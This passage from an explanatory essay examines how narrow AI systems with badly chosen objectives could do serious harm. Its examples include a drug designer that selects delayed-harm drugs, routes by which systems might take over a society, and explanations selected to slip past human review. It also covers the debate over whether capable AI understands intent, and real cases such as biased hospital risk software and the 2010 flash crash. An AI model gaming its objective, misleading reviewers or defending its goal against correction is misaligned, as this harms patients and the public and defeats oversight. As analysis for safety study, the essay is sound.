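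The ranking also depends on where the scales begin. Suppose we take 4 points off every score, as if zero stood for a slightly higher level of ability. The generalist then has a power of 216, the system with two moderate strengths has 256 and the specialist has 96. Multiplying scores makes sense only if the scales have a meaningful zero, and it isn't obvious what zero social intelligence would be.

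*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of placing all minds on a single line, with narrow AI below humans even when it excels at its tasks. Armstrong's triples avoid this mistake by using separate scores, which show where a system is strong and where it is weak. But multiplying the scores puts every system back on a single line and hides what each one could do.

### Joining specialists together

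A developer might connect several specialists to combine the strengths of specialized and general systems. Armstrong acknowledged this as a strong reply to his doubts about general intelligence, and said that he usually pictured AI risk as coming from networked specialists. To keep specialists ahead in his model, he therefore had to assume that they are hard to combine. In his example, joining a specialist rated (100, 5, 5) to one rated (5, 100, 5) produces a system rated only (21, 21, 5). The product of its ratings is 2,205, less than the 2,500 for each specialist alone.

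The model's conclusion depends largely on this assumption. If the two systems combined perfectly, with each contributing its best score, they would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000.

One commenter thought the problem was already solved by the weighted majority algorithm, a well-understood method that combines predictions from several algorithms and gives more influence to those that have been right most often. The reply was that this works when all the algorithms predict the same thing, but the hard part is connecting systems that do different things. For example, someone planning a voyage like Columbus's has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and experts on each task can't settle that by voting.

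*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes the hypothesis that general ability consists of many narrow optimisers glued together. If so, specialists can combine well, and the result is a general system. Armstrong's assumption might then hold only for early attempts to combine specialists.

Based on the model, he suggested that the most dangerous type of AI might have an overwhelming advantage in one kind of intelligence and a bare minimum of the others. The minimum is essential because the model gives (100, 0, 0) a power of zero. Taken literally, this implies that a system good at only one thing is harmless.

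That conclusion holds only if the system has to work alone, as the rivals in the model do. Most real systems work inside organisations that supply whatever they lack. A drug-design program has no social skills, but the company that owns it has salespeople, lawyers and factories. One commenter noted that even a narrow tool becomes the kind of system Armstrong feared once it has a human user. The program's influence therefore doesn't depend on its own weakest score, which makes Armstrong's next example possible.

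### A drug designer with a fifty-year target

The second post describes a system that is extremely good at designing medicines, an idea Armstrong credited partly to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. The system's objective is to reduce human mortality in 50 years' time. It has access only to research on human biology and on how disease spreads through populations, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve its drugs.

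The intended goal is obviously for people to live longer and healthier lives. But if "mortality" means the number of people who die in the fiftieth year, there are two ways to reduce it. One is to make people healthier, and the other is to make sure that few people are left to die. The second scores far better, as some invented figures show:

| Outcome | People alive at the start of year 50 | Share who die that year | Deaths that year |
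|---|---|---|---|
| No new drug | 10 billion | 1% | 100 million |
| Excellent drug | 10 billion | 0.5% | 50 million |
| Drug that removes most of the population earlier | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |

On this objective, the disaster scores 500 times better than a drug that halves everyone's risk of death, which would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. This happens because the objective counts deaths without considering how many people are alive, and ignores every death before the fiftieth year. Those earlier deaths even improve the score, because somebody who dies in year 20 can't die in year 50.

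FDA approval is supposed to rule out harmful drugs. In Armstrong's example, the developers represent approval to the system as a condition that, over the first few years, nobody dies from the drug and people's health improves somewhat. The condition covers only those first years and the objective covers only the end, so neither covers the decades in between. The best-scoring drug is therefore one that helps people during the trial and later kills or sterilizes them. A drug would also score better by affecting as many people as possible, not only those with the disease.

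The system can find this drug without understanding deception. It searches for designs that meet the condition, then ranks them by the objective. Drugs that cause harm in the first year fail the condition, while harmless drugs pass but rank below drugs that cause harm later. The process therefore selects drugs whose harm comes too late for the test to detect. This is worse than an ordinary drug trial missing a rare side effect, because the drug scores highly because of the harm.

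Optimisation pressure matters as much here as it did for the route planner. A program that makes small changes to existing medicines would probably never find such a drug. Armstrong's system must be able to design a drug with precise effects decades later, which is much harder than predicting whether a molecule will bind to a target.

He accepted that this system would be less threatening than a general one, which could also plan for the ways people might try to stop it. But he still thought it was dangerous enough that researchers shouldn't worry only about general intelligence. He suggested that superhuman skill at hacking, social manipulation or technology research might also be devastating on its own.

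### Would anyone choose this objective?

Several commenters thought Armstrong's example worked because he chose an absurd objective. One argued that someone with a system that understands biochemistry would ask it for a protein that binds to a particular molecule, not for a better world. Another noted that medical statisticians define mortality as deaths divided by population, so a smaller population wouldn't automatically improve the figure.

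Using a rate helps, but doesn't fully fix the objective. One reply was that a system with a target death rate for the fiftieth year could still try to kill people before then. A death rate can also fall because the people most likely to die are already dead. Suppose that 80 people in every 100 have a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year, and the other 20, who are old or ill, have a 6% chance. The overall rate is 1.6%. If those 20 die before the fiftieth year, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though no survivor is healthier.

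A commenter suggested a better objective, the chance of death for people who are already alive. If the developers measured it over the whole fifty years, every early death would count against the drug. This objective would still leave out whether people can have children and how ill they feel, but the system would have no reason to worsen either unless doing so helped people survive.

Asking the system only for a protein that binds to a molecule removes the danger in a different way. The resulting drug might still be toxic, and the harm might appear late. But late harm wouldn't improve the score, so the system wouldn't search for it, and ordinary trials would have their usual chance of catching problems.

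This objection is enough to reject the example as a prediction. A competent drug company has no reason to give a system this target when several better ones are available. The example is still useful as a warning about two mistakes that are easy to make when they are less obvious: counting a total where a rate is needed, and measuring the end of a period while ignoring what happens during it. For example, a hospital that counts only deaths on its own wards could improve its record by sending dying patients home.

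### Is the system really narrow?

Another objection is that Armstrong's example tacitly assumes general intelligence. The system has to predict what a drug will do to billions of people over fifty years, and one commenter on *Another type of intelligence explosion*, the third post, called this a general skill rather than a narrow one.

A related argument was that even the concept of mortality is too difficult for a narrow system. Doctors know that the line between life and death is blurred, and instructions about the real world soon depend on vague words. Suppose someone asks a system to remove mercury from the rivers of Ohio while changing nothing else. It can't, because removing the mercury would require changes upstream, perhaps at a coal power plant. If the person then allows changes to anything that isn't "important", the system needs a broad understanding of human life to know what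 counts as important.

The reply to the argument about mortality was that a crude definition of death may be enough. Whether someone's heart has stopped is easy to encode, and a system that designs drugs has few ways to exploit the difference between a stopped heart and death. Another reply was that a program can predict how populations behave from statistics, without representing individual minds. The mercury example arguably supports Armstrong, because a system that can't tell what is important can still carry out an instruction that leaves out something important, though it would do so badly.

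But the objection is partly right. The system can't learn its strategy by trial and error, because the first result would arrive after fifty years. It has to predict how a drug would affect the size of the population, and a program that only models how molecules bind can't do that. The system therefore needs expertise in at least two domains, biochemistry and epidemiology. That might put it around G.2 or G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, well below the top level, G.5. It wouldn't need to hold a conversation, write software or run a business.

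So this objection narrows the example without refuting it. The danger comes from a system that can model how its outputs affect whatever its objective measures. If the objective concerns the whole population, the system needs some information about populations, but not about everything else.

### Would people notice in time?

One commenter argued that a system that doesn't model human minds has no reason to hide its plan, and that a system that designs drugs would lack the social skills to lie convincingly. Its developers could ask it to explain fully how each drug achieves the goal, see the problem, change the objective and try again.

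Someone replied that explaining a plan to people also takes some understanding of them. A system that can't represent minds at all may be unable to interpret a request for a full explanation, and might just produce a drug design and a list of estimated improvements. The list could accurately include "reduced mortality" without anyone realising that this meant most people were already dead.

Repeated attempts add another problem, because any explanation a person can follow has to leave out detail. If developers reject every design whose explanation reveals something terrible and keep the first one that sounds fine, they may select for explanations that omit the terrible part. This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, with a reassuring explanation as the proxy for a safe drug.

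Commenters who trusted disclosure sensibly suggested asking questions with short factual answers. A system that predicts population already calculates the answer to "How many people will be alive in 50 years?", and asking it that question would expose Armstrong's drug at once. But somebody has to think of asking, and a developer who had thought about population size would probably have written a better objective in the first place. Disclosure is therefore a strong safeguard only against errors that people already suspect.

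Another commenter argued that a person always stands between a narrow system and the world and can control the system's output. In the example, however, regulators have already reviewed the drug, and the system designed it to pass. *Tools versus agents* discusses a similar safeguard, in which a system only lists possible plans and people choose among them. Even a list full of horrific plans would be useful, because it would show developers what to correct. But the safeguard works only if people can understand the options and safely read them. A molecule's formula doesn't reveal what the drug will do in twenty years, so a reviewer might approve it without understanding the choice.

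Human review is more effective if it continues after approval. Regulators could release the drug to a small group and wait, or keep monitoring patients after the trial ends. A harm that began in year 6 would then reach only people who had already taken the drug. To shrink the world's population, the drug would have to reach nearly everyone before anyone noticed a problem. A narrow system that has finished its design can't respond to this monitoring, because it doesn't model regulators and has no plan for being caught.

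So human review greatly limits the scale of harm in the example but doesn't rule it out. Terrible harm to millions of patients is easier to believe than human extinction, which would require worldwide use, a long delay and a failure by every health authority to spot the pattern. A narrow system would depend on luck or careless people for those conditions, whereas a general system might try to arrange them.

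A commenter on the third post made this contrast more sharply, and argued that general AI is a threat because it could understand the world well enough to defend its goal against anyone who tried to change it. The commenter thought a narrow system that follows its instructions too literally is more like a robot vacuum cleaner that empties its bag so that it can collect the same dust again. It might hurt some people, as a bulldozer would with a brick on the accelerator, but it wouldn't wipe out the species. The comparison is fair to the extent that a narrow system won't resist being switched off. But switching it off is little help if the damage is already irreversible. For example, switching off a system that designs drugs does nothing for people who have already taken a harmful one.

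### A specialist that suddenly learns something else

In the third post, Armstrong describes how a narrow system might stop being narrow. He and Wei Dai had agreed that having some general intelligence, as humans seem to, is a great advantage, although further gains might help less. A very powerful narrow system could therefore become much more dangerous if it gained a little general intelligence.

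People usually imagine an "intelligence explosion" as a system suddenly becoming far better at something it could already do. Armstrong called this a gain of aptitude, and thought developers might be able to prepare for it by watching for a sharp rise in the system's ability. He contrasted it with a gain of function, in which a brilliant but narrow system suddenly acquires abilities in other domains. Developers could easily miss this, because the system might still be worse than an average person at everything outside its speciality. Armstrong therefore warned against ignoring even crude new abilities in a narrow system.

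His model of power shows why small gains could matter so much. If $P$ is a system's power and $s_i$ is one of its scores, each extra point in that domain adds

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i} = \frac{P}{s_i}$$

An extra point adds more power in a weak domain than in a strong one. For a system at (100, 5, 5), one more point in either weak domain adds 500 to its power, while one more in its strong domain would add only 25 if the scale went past 100. If a system at (100, 1, 1) improves to (100, 5, 5), its power rises from 100 to 2,500. Someone testing it would find its main skill unchanged and its other two still very poor.

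One commenter proposed regularly giving every AI system a set of simple tests in many domains. A narrow system would normally fail them, so a pass would be a warning sign. This seems sensible, would take little effort, and addresses the weakness of tracking only one skill. However, the tests would have to detect small improvements at low skill levels, because a rise from 1 to 5 matters in the model and a test with a human-level pass mark would miss it. They would also cover only the domains their designers thought to include.

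It is less clear why a narrow system would make such a leap. One commenter objected that a program able to translate a thousand languages won't suddenly learn to build nuclear weapons so that it can translate more pages. Another replied that this depends on whether general ability takes a hundred gradual improvements or a single one in the right place. They thought skill at modelling a thousand different situations might be dangerous, even though skill at translating a thousand languages is not.

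Training a system to be very good at one thing could also make it more generally capable. In *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, considered a system trained only on medicine. Some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so a system that became good enough at medicine might become capable in other areas too. MIRI thinks a large and capable enough system would plausibly become dangerous, with ideas and goals of its own. But it thinks developers might be able to push a narrow science system further than a general one before the first warning signs appeared, and perhaps get cures for cancer before they had to stop.

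This makes Armstrong's scenario more plausible by giving a reason for new abilities to emerge from specialised training, but less plausible because the process it describes has warning signs along the way. For the scenario to happen suddenly, new abilities would have to appear faster than anyone tests for them, and Armstrong gave no example of this happening.

Specialisation may be least reassuring in AI research itself. A commenter on the first post imagined a system that specialises in creating other specialised systems. It could be excellent at building them but terrible at choosing their goals. Its own skill would remain narrow, but the systems it built could together cover many domains.

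### One route or many

A participant in the discussion of the first post pointed out what may be the biggest advantage of generality, which is being able to choose among ways of taking over a society. Some ways are much easier than others, and nobody knows in advance which are easiest. A general system can search through many and abandon those that look unpromising, whereas a narrow system can succeed only by the one within its domain.

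Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. A narrow system limited to one route succeeds 10% of the time. A general system that can try all ten has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. If it can tell which routes are easiest, it may need only one attempt. The same arithmetic applies to accidental harm, since a general system also has more harmful ways to score well.

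The generalist's advantage matters less if one route is good enough. Another participant argued that a narrow system could be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that more power might then make no difference. A specialist with a 70% chance of succeeding by its single route would be more dangerous than the generalist in this example. But people who know a system's domain can concentrate their defences there. One commenter suggested that a system built to make paperclips but poor at mining and research could be contained before it discovered anything that would make it unstoppable.

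That defence becomes harder when there are many narrow systems. The same commenter worried that several competing specialists would together explore more strategies and make a response harder to coordinate. Ten narrow systems, each with a different route that has a 10% chance of working, would have the same 65% chance of at least one success as the single general system.

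## Would an AI able to do serious harm also understand what was meant?

Armstrong's drug designer is dangerous because it is extremely good at designing drugs but doesn't understand why people want mortality to fall. Sceptics have argued that a real system is unlikely to have that much skill and so little understanding. A system below a certain level of ability is too weak to do serious harm, and sceptics say that one above another level understands its instructions too well to misread them. The threat range lies between these levels, so it would be empty if systems came to understand their instructions before they could do serious harm.

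Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale from 0 to 100, and a system needed a score of 60 to do serious harm. If every system above 50 understood what people meant, every system able to do serious harm would understand too. If understanding came only at 80, systems between 60 and 80 could do serious harm without understanding what people meant.

Less general systems can't be placed on a single scale of ability. A system could score 95 at designing drugs and 0 at understanding people. Such a system would never reach the upper boundary, however much its drug design improved. Even above the boundary, people are protected only if a system that understands an instruction acts on that understanding. In a long debate on LessWrong between 2013 and 2015, participants argued mostly about whether such a system would do so, and they mostly had general systems in mind.

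### Do narrow systems fail by stopping?

One sceptic in the debate compared how narrow AI fails with how people warned that general AI would fail:

| Question | Narrow AI | General AI, according to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Could it, in principle, do what people intend? | Yes | Yes |
| When does it fail to? | When it is broken, for example because it mismanages its memory | Always, unless someone has proved that it has a perfect encoding of human values or a safe way to get one |
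| What happens then? | It crashes, freezes or halts | It works superhumanly well, and uses its abilities to deceive and overpower people |
| What if people limit its resources, space or running time? | It stays within the limits unless it has a fatal flaw | It always removes the limits or gets round them |

The last column is a caricature. The sceptic's point was that nobody had explained why software should fail in one way until it becomes general and then in a completely different way. The sceptic also argued that engineers want a system to prevent errors, just as they want its other abilities. On this view, a system no better than people at preventing errors would not threaten humanity's existence. To build a better one, engineers would first have to become dramatically better at catching errors themselves, and they would then be too careful to cause a catastrophe by mistake.

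This argument treats a wrong objective as a malfunction. Engineers can become much better at catching malfunctions and still choose the wrong objective.

The column for narrow AI is also wrong. Pan and colleagues' larger traffic controller didn't freeze or halt, and would have kept leaving cars stuck on the slip road for as long as anyone ran it. Narrow systems can therefore also fail by achieving the wrong goal. And stopping isn't always safe, for example when a car's software freezes on a motorway with traffic behind it.

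Another participant pointed out that an AI connected to a car can be dangerous in at least every way a human driver can. Someone objected that this was a failure to function, which is unrelated to competently pursuing a bad goal. The reply was that the two differ only in processing power and training data. That is too strong, because more training can also fix a failure to function, but it does fit the traffic controller.

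### Loosemore's objection

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a more careful sceptical argument in response to scenarios like the "dopamine drip", in which people tell an AI to make humans happy and it gives everyone intravenous dopamine.

Loosemore objected that the scenario is inconsistent. It describes an AI that can outwit the whole human race, yet concludes that it can make people happy by doing something they all say would not make them happy. To stop people from switching it off, the AI would have to handle countless other subtleties of the same kind. Loosemore saw no reason to expect it to handle all of those brilliantly and fail so badly at this one, and he thought that anyone who believed in such a system had to show how it could exist. His opponents often took him to be saying that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. He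 rejected this version, although he had invited it by writing that dumb AIs are not an existential threat.

He also assumed that the engineers had done their best. The scenarios were supposed to show that even well-meant goals lead to disaster, so he thought it unfair to reply that engineers might not bother with an obvious fix.

Loosemore's fix was to make the system judge every plan against a huge number of weak constraints, each of which counts for or against a conclusion without settling it. He compared this to how people recognise a scene from a thousand clues that come to fit together, and quickly notice any clue that strongly conflicts with the rest. He argued that such a system would choose the dopamine drip only if most of its constraints failed at once, and independently.

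Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a system has 1,000 constraints, each with a 10% chance of pointing the wrong way. If the errors are independent, the chance that most of the constraints are wrong is practically zero. But if the system learned them all from the same data, a single gap in the data could make most of them wrong at once. A critic in the debate worried instead that people disagree about what is good, whereas a picture has a right interpretation. Intelligent people have defended forced sterilisation, for example, so a system that weighed human opinions might defend it too.

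Even if Loosemore was right about systems with thousands of constraints, most narrow systems have very few. A route planner compares routes only by travel time, so it would send a lorry past a school if that were the fastest route.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known reply to this kind of scepticism in 2013. He imagined someone asking a superintelligence to fulfil their values, with terrible results. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody designed this one to hate people. The remaining possibility is that it understands the wish but pursues something else. In Bensinger's phrase, the genie knows, but doesn't care. "Caring" here means only that a consideration affects what the system pursues.

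This also gives an answer to Loosemore's question about why a brilliant system would fail at only one thing. Bensinger observed that intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while sharing human values helps with few. False beliefs interfere with whatever goal a system is pursuing, so a capable system has a reason to correct them. It has no similar reason to correct a wrong objective, because having that objective doesn't make it harder to achieve.

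One sceptic tested this idea by imagining a robot that attends university and kills a student who is blocking its way to class. The sceptic argued that designers who failed to predict this would also fail to predict mistakes that damage the robot, such as breaking its own arm after confusing it with the student's. But training corrects mistakes that damage the robot more easily. If developers reward the robot for getting to class, a broken arm lowers its score, while the student's death doesn't unless the developers thought to include it.

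Bensinger thought that telling a system to do what its programmers mean would fail because of timing. He pictured a "seed AI", an early program that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. The programmers have to write its objective at the start, when it cannot yet understand "do what we mean". By the time it can, it is already pursuing the objective they wrote, and nothing in that objective makes it switch to what they meant.

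Another commenter noticed that Loosemore and his opponents were picturing different machines. Loosemore assumed a uniform system that uses the same knowledge to interpret its goal and to make its plans. His opponents assumed that the goal is stored in a separate component, which the system's knowledge of people doesn't alter. For example, programmers might write a function called "programmersSatisfied" that contains a poor formula for satisfaction. Maximising that formula doesn't require a planner to check whether it measures satisfaction accurately. Each side's conclusion followed from its own assumption, which may be why neither persuaded the other.

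A commenter writing as XiXiDu argued that each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and at doing it. XiXiDu asked why a later generation would suddenly become superhuman at understanding what people mean but catastrophically worse than its predecessors at doing it, when such a product would fail in testing or lose to its competitors. One reply was that software has never had the goal of doing what people mean, and that no series of updates to Google Maps would change this. Another was that competition would favour products that satisfy people's short-term desires, but not necessarily their long-term ones.

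XiXiDu's trend has held up better as a forecast than the reply about Google Maps, since language models have become much better at carrying out loosely worded requests. The point about short-term desires is still a good one, because a feed-ranking system can get better every year at finding posts that people click on without getting better at finding posts they are glad to have read.

### Software that plans radiation treatment

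One commenter thought the debate was overlooking systems that were already both clever and dangerous, such as software that designs radiation treatment for cancer patients. The software works from images of the tumour, and a doctor checks its plan. It solves a hard problem, but if it optimises the wrong function, patients do worse than they could have.

Suppose the objective given to radiotherapy planning software rewards the dose that reaches the tumour and penalises any dose to the spinal cord, but leaves out the salivary glands. The software will aim a beam through the glands whenever this improves the score even slightly. Finding the best plan requires detailed knowledge of how radiation passes through tissue, but not of what it is like to live with a permanently dry mouth.

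A doctor who knows about the omission can correct it. A smaller error would be harder to notice. If faulty plans raised the rate of some complication from 10% to 12%, a doctor with 100 patients a year would see about 12 cases instead of 10, when the number already varies by about three from year to year by chance. If hospitals used the same software on 500,000 patients, it would harm 10,000 more people. (These figures are invented, but the difficulty of spotting small effects in small samples is real.)

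The reply was that such software isn't smart or dangerous in the sense that mattered to the debate, because it can't outsmart people or escape confinement. That is true, and the commenter had already agreed that no existing AI seemed capable of ending civilisation. But the reply changes the question from whether a system can do serious harm to whether it can defeat people who are trying to stop it. Radiation software can do serious harm without escaping, because hospital staff carry out its plans. Confining it wouldn't prevent this harm if the staff still used its output.

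### Power that people hand over

Loosemore's objection applies most strongly to narrow systems that have to gain power against opposition. Such a system would need to predict what people will do, and it is unclear how it could do that without knowing anything about what they want. But when people give a system power, for example by putting it in charge of a city's traffic or a hospital's treatment plans, it needs only the skill they chose it for.

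The upper boundary is supposed to protect people because a capable system will understand them, but a narrow system can be highly capable in its domain without understanding people at all. So whether a narrow system is inside the threat range depends on the lower boundary. That boundary isn't a fixed level of ability, because a system's reach can grow without any change to its code.

*Threat Model Literature Review* makes a similar concession in summarizing one argument about AI risk. According to the summary, keeping systems special-purpose is a possible way to limit their capabilities, but there are strong incentives to build general ones, and some special-purpose systems can be dangerous too. The argument is about systems that seek power, so a focus on general AI would be more natural there than in most arguments about AI risk.

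An AI's ignorance of people does provide some protection, because a system that plans radiation treatment, for example, won't hide its errors. How much harm those errors do depends on how soon someone checks for them.

Some narrow systems can also predict people's behaviour without understanding what they want. A feed-ranking system has to predict behaviour very accurately, but it can do this from records of what people clicked on, without any representation of whether they approved of the result. This could be worse than complete ignorance, because the system can influence people but lacks the knowledge that might have restrained it.

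### What language models changed

Language models gave the sceptics much better evidence. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant by ordinary requests and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think AI safety is somewhat easier than they had thought.

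Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying which outcomes are valuable so that a machine can tell them from the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had illustrated the difficulty with a person who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A wish-granting device could grant this by throwing her out of the building. The person also wants her alive and unhurt, but never said so. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of how AI would behave. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

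Barnett noted that a system might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, which would make its understanding useless. GPT-4, however, could say which outcomes were good or bad almost as reliably as an average person, so developers could use a later model's answers as the objective for another system. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he accepted that getting a system to pursue the objective was a separate problem. He did claim that MIRI had once considered it hard both to specify such an objective and to get a system to pursue it, and that specifying it now looked much easier.

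Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had not accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people, and that Yudkowsky had missed the difference between understanding values and making them available in a usable form.

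A commenter tried to simplify the remaining disagreement. If human values are complicated, developers are very unlikely to get them into a machine by luck, but they may no longer have to write them all out, because a short piece of code can tell the machine to ask a language model what is good. Another participant objected that code telling the machine to phone a random person would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The reply was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks the context for the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could use all the information the system has.

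That answer is convincing for everyday decisions, but it doesn't address optimisation pressure. A language model that scores outcomes for another system does the same job as Gao and colleagues' reward models, so heavy optimisation could make its scores misleading too. It can be right about mothers in burning buildings and still give a high score to some strange plan that nobody has described to it. Barnett's evidence shows that developers can get a much better proxy than they used to have, but not how much optimisation that proxy can withstand.

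Other participants questioned whether anyone could say what GPT-4 "really" cared about. One asked what evidence could show that it merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models did care about people's preferences, and that the important question was whether more powerful ones would do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much greater optimisation pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without filters on its inputs or outputs. Experiments can measure that behaviour without settling what "care" means.

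Language models also weaken Bensinger's argument about timing. His seed AI receives its objective before it can understand what people mean. Developers of language models do the reverse, training a model first on an enormous amount of human writing and then to be helpful. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, quoted by Barnett, conceded that the two of them had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

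The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this point in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He agrees that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But he thinks a system that learns such concepts early is more likely to end up with motives based on them. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which shaped human desires without making people want to maximise their genetic fitness. Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have given people that motive directly, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Developers, by contrast, can train a model to be honest when it already has the concept of honesty.

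He also finds it significant that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that some people treat every case of a model behaving badly as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. That is fair, although good behaviour in ordinary use is weaker evidence of how a system would act when it could gain a lot by behaving badly.

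Carlsmith still thinks that the motives of these systems are probably strange in ways that will affect their behaviour. He hopes this matters less if developers aim for systems that follow instructions safely, instead of systems they would trust to run the world. A system that optimises the future without limit would need almost exactly the right values, whereas one that follows instructions mainly has to refuse to deceive its users or seize power, and it could refuse for reasons no human would have. He compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain systems smarter than people.

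All of this evidence concerns systems that contain a language model. A radiation planner that only calculates doses still has no understanding of what its developers meant. Its developers could, however, describe the objective to a language model and ask what is missing. A good model would very likely identify the flaw in the drug designer's objective. It would be less likely to identify an omission that depends on how a particular hospital works, unless someone had also described how that hospital works.

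## What harm have narrow systems with wrong objectives done?

American hospitals have used software to decide which patients get extra help, and its objective had a flaw similar to the one in the invented radiation example. Researchers and regulators have also studied badly chosen objectives in financial markets and social media feeds. The share of the harm that came from the objective is clearer in some cases than in others.

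### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This care is expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest examples. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified its seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

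The intended goal was to find the sickest patients, but the objective was to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people usually cost more to treat, but cost also depends on whether people can get treatment, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the software's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely see, and could compare them with medical records. If the scores measured need fairly, Black and white patients with the same score $R$ would have the same average health $H$:

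$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The hospital automatically identified patients for extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The gap arose because Black patients' care cost less relative to how ill they were. Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). That is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, though the comparison is crude because some illnesses cost more to treat than others. Black patients also made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives emergencies caused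 by diabetes and high blood pressure as examples of the care they received.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that completely removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better proxy might remove only part of it. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so anyone who compared 17.7% with that figure might have thought the software favoured them, because the error shows up only when the comparison accounts for how ill people were.

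There is strong evidence that the objective caused the disparity. The health policy foundation NIHCM reports that the bias falls significantly when the software considers health as well as spending. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* uses this case to show that software can worsen disparities without using race as an input. It is less clear how much harm followed. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who missed out on extra care but not how much sicker those people became, though they note that health systems widely consider this kind of care effective.

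The software only scored patients, and it had influence because the hospital acted on its scores. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their doctors whether extra care would help. This review can't have corrected much of the disparity, since Black patients still made up only 18.2% of those in the scheme. As with the radiation software, a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

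The researchers then worked with the software's provider to test a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness as well as costs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that this version was much fairer and more accurate. It also cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, although Obermeyer and colleagues considered the algorithm typical of the industry.

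The study also changed what people look for. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* included a question about whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. But two years later, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking software already in use.

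### A program that sold by volume alone

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The figures here come from the staff's summary, which MarketWatch printed in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

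Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-Minis", futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program whose objective was to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly the sale went through. If $V_{t-1}$ is the number of contracts that changed hands in the last minute, the number to sell in the next one is roughly

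$$0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Normally a busy market has plenty of buyers, so selling more when volume is high has little effect on the price. The proxy fails when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If frightened traders then double the volume by reselling to each other, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

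That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought some of the first contracts and soon started reselling them. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program sold faster as volume rose. The price of E-Minis fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

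The fall had already spread to individual shares because some traders had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms' trading systems also paused automatically when prices dropped, so some shares briefly had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. But over 98% of the shares traded stayed within 10% of their earlier price. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the extreme trades. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

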